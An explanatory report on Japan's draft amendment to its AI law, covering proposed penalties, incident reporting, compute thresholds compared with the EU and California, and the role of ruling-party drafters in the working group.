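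A government panel outlined the draft bill on 27 November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). Companies would have to report serious incidents, according to the Chinese site IT Home (IT之家), citing Kyodo. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) describes on-site inspections, fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison for individuals. The fine is small for a company that trains frontier models, and the EU's rules set a fixed sum of €35 million, dozens of times larger. Executives may worry more about inspections and prison.

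The government also has to decide which models the law would cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶. These thresholds are easy to check, but members of the working group expected developers to need less computing power over time, so a dangerous model could fall below them. They also wanted tests of what a model can do. Someone would have to run those tests or check the developer's own, so the choice of legal criteria depends partly on J-AISI's capacity.

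The amendment moves the LDP's 2024 request for binding rules on frontier models from *no sign found* to *taken up in part*, because the government has outlined a bill but the Diet has not passed it. Three of the working group's seven members, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Jun Okada and the Hitotsubashi professor Naoto Ikegai, helped write the party's February 2024 draft.

That does not show that their draft caused the change. The Cabinet Office set up the group because of growing concern that powerful AI could endanger lives through misuse or unexpected behavior. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* reported that the party had pressed for more oversight again in May 2026. The three drafters had a proposal ready when new worries brought the government back to the question more than two and a half years later.
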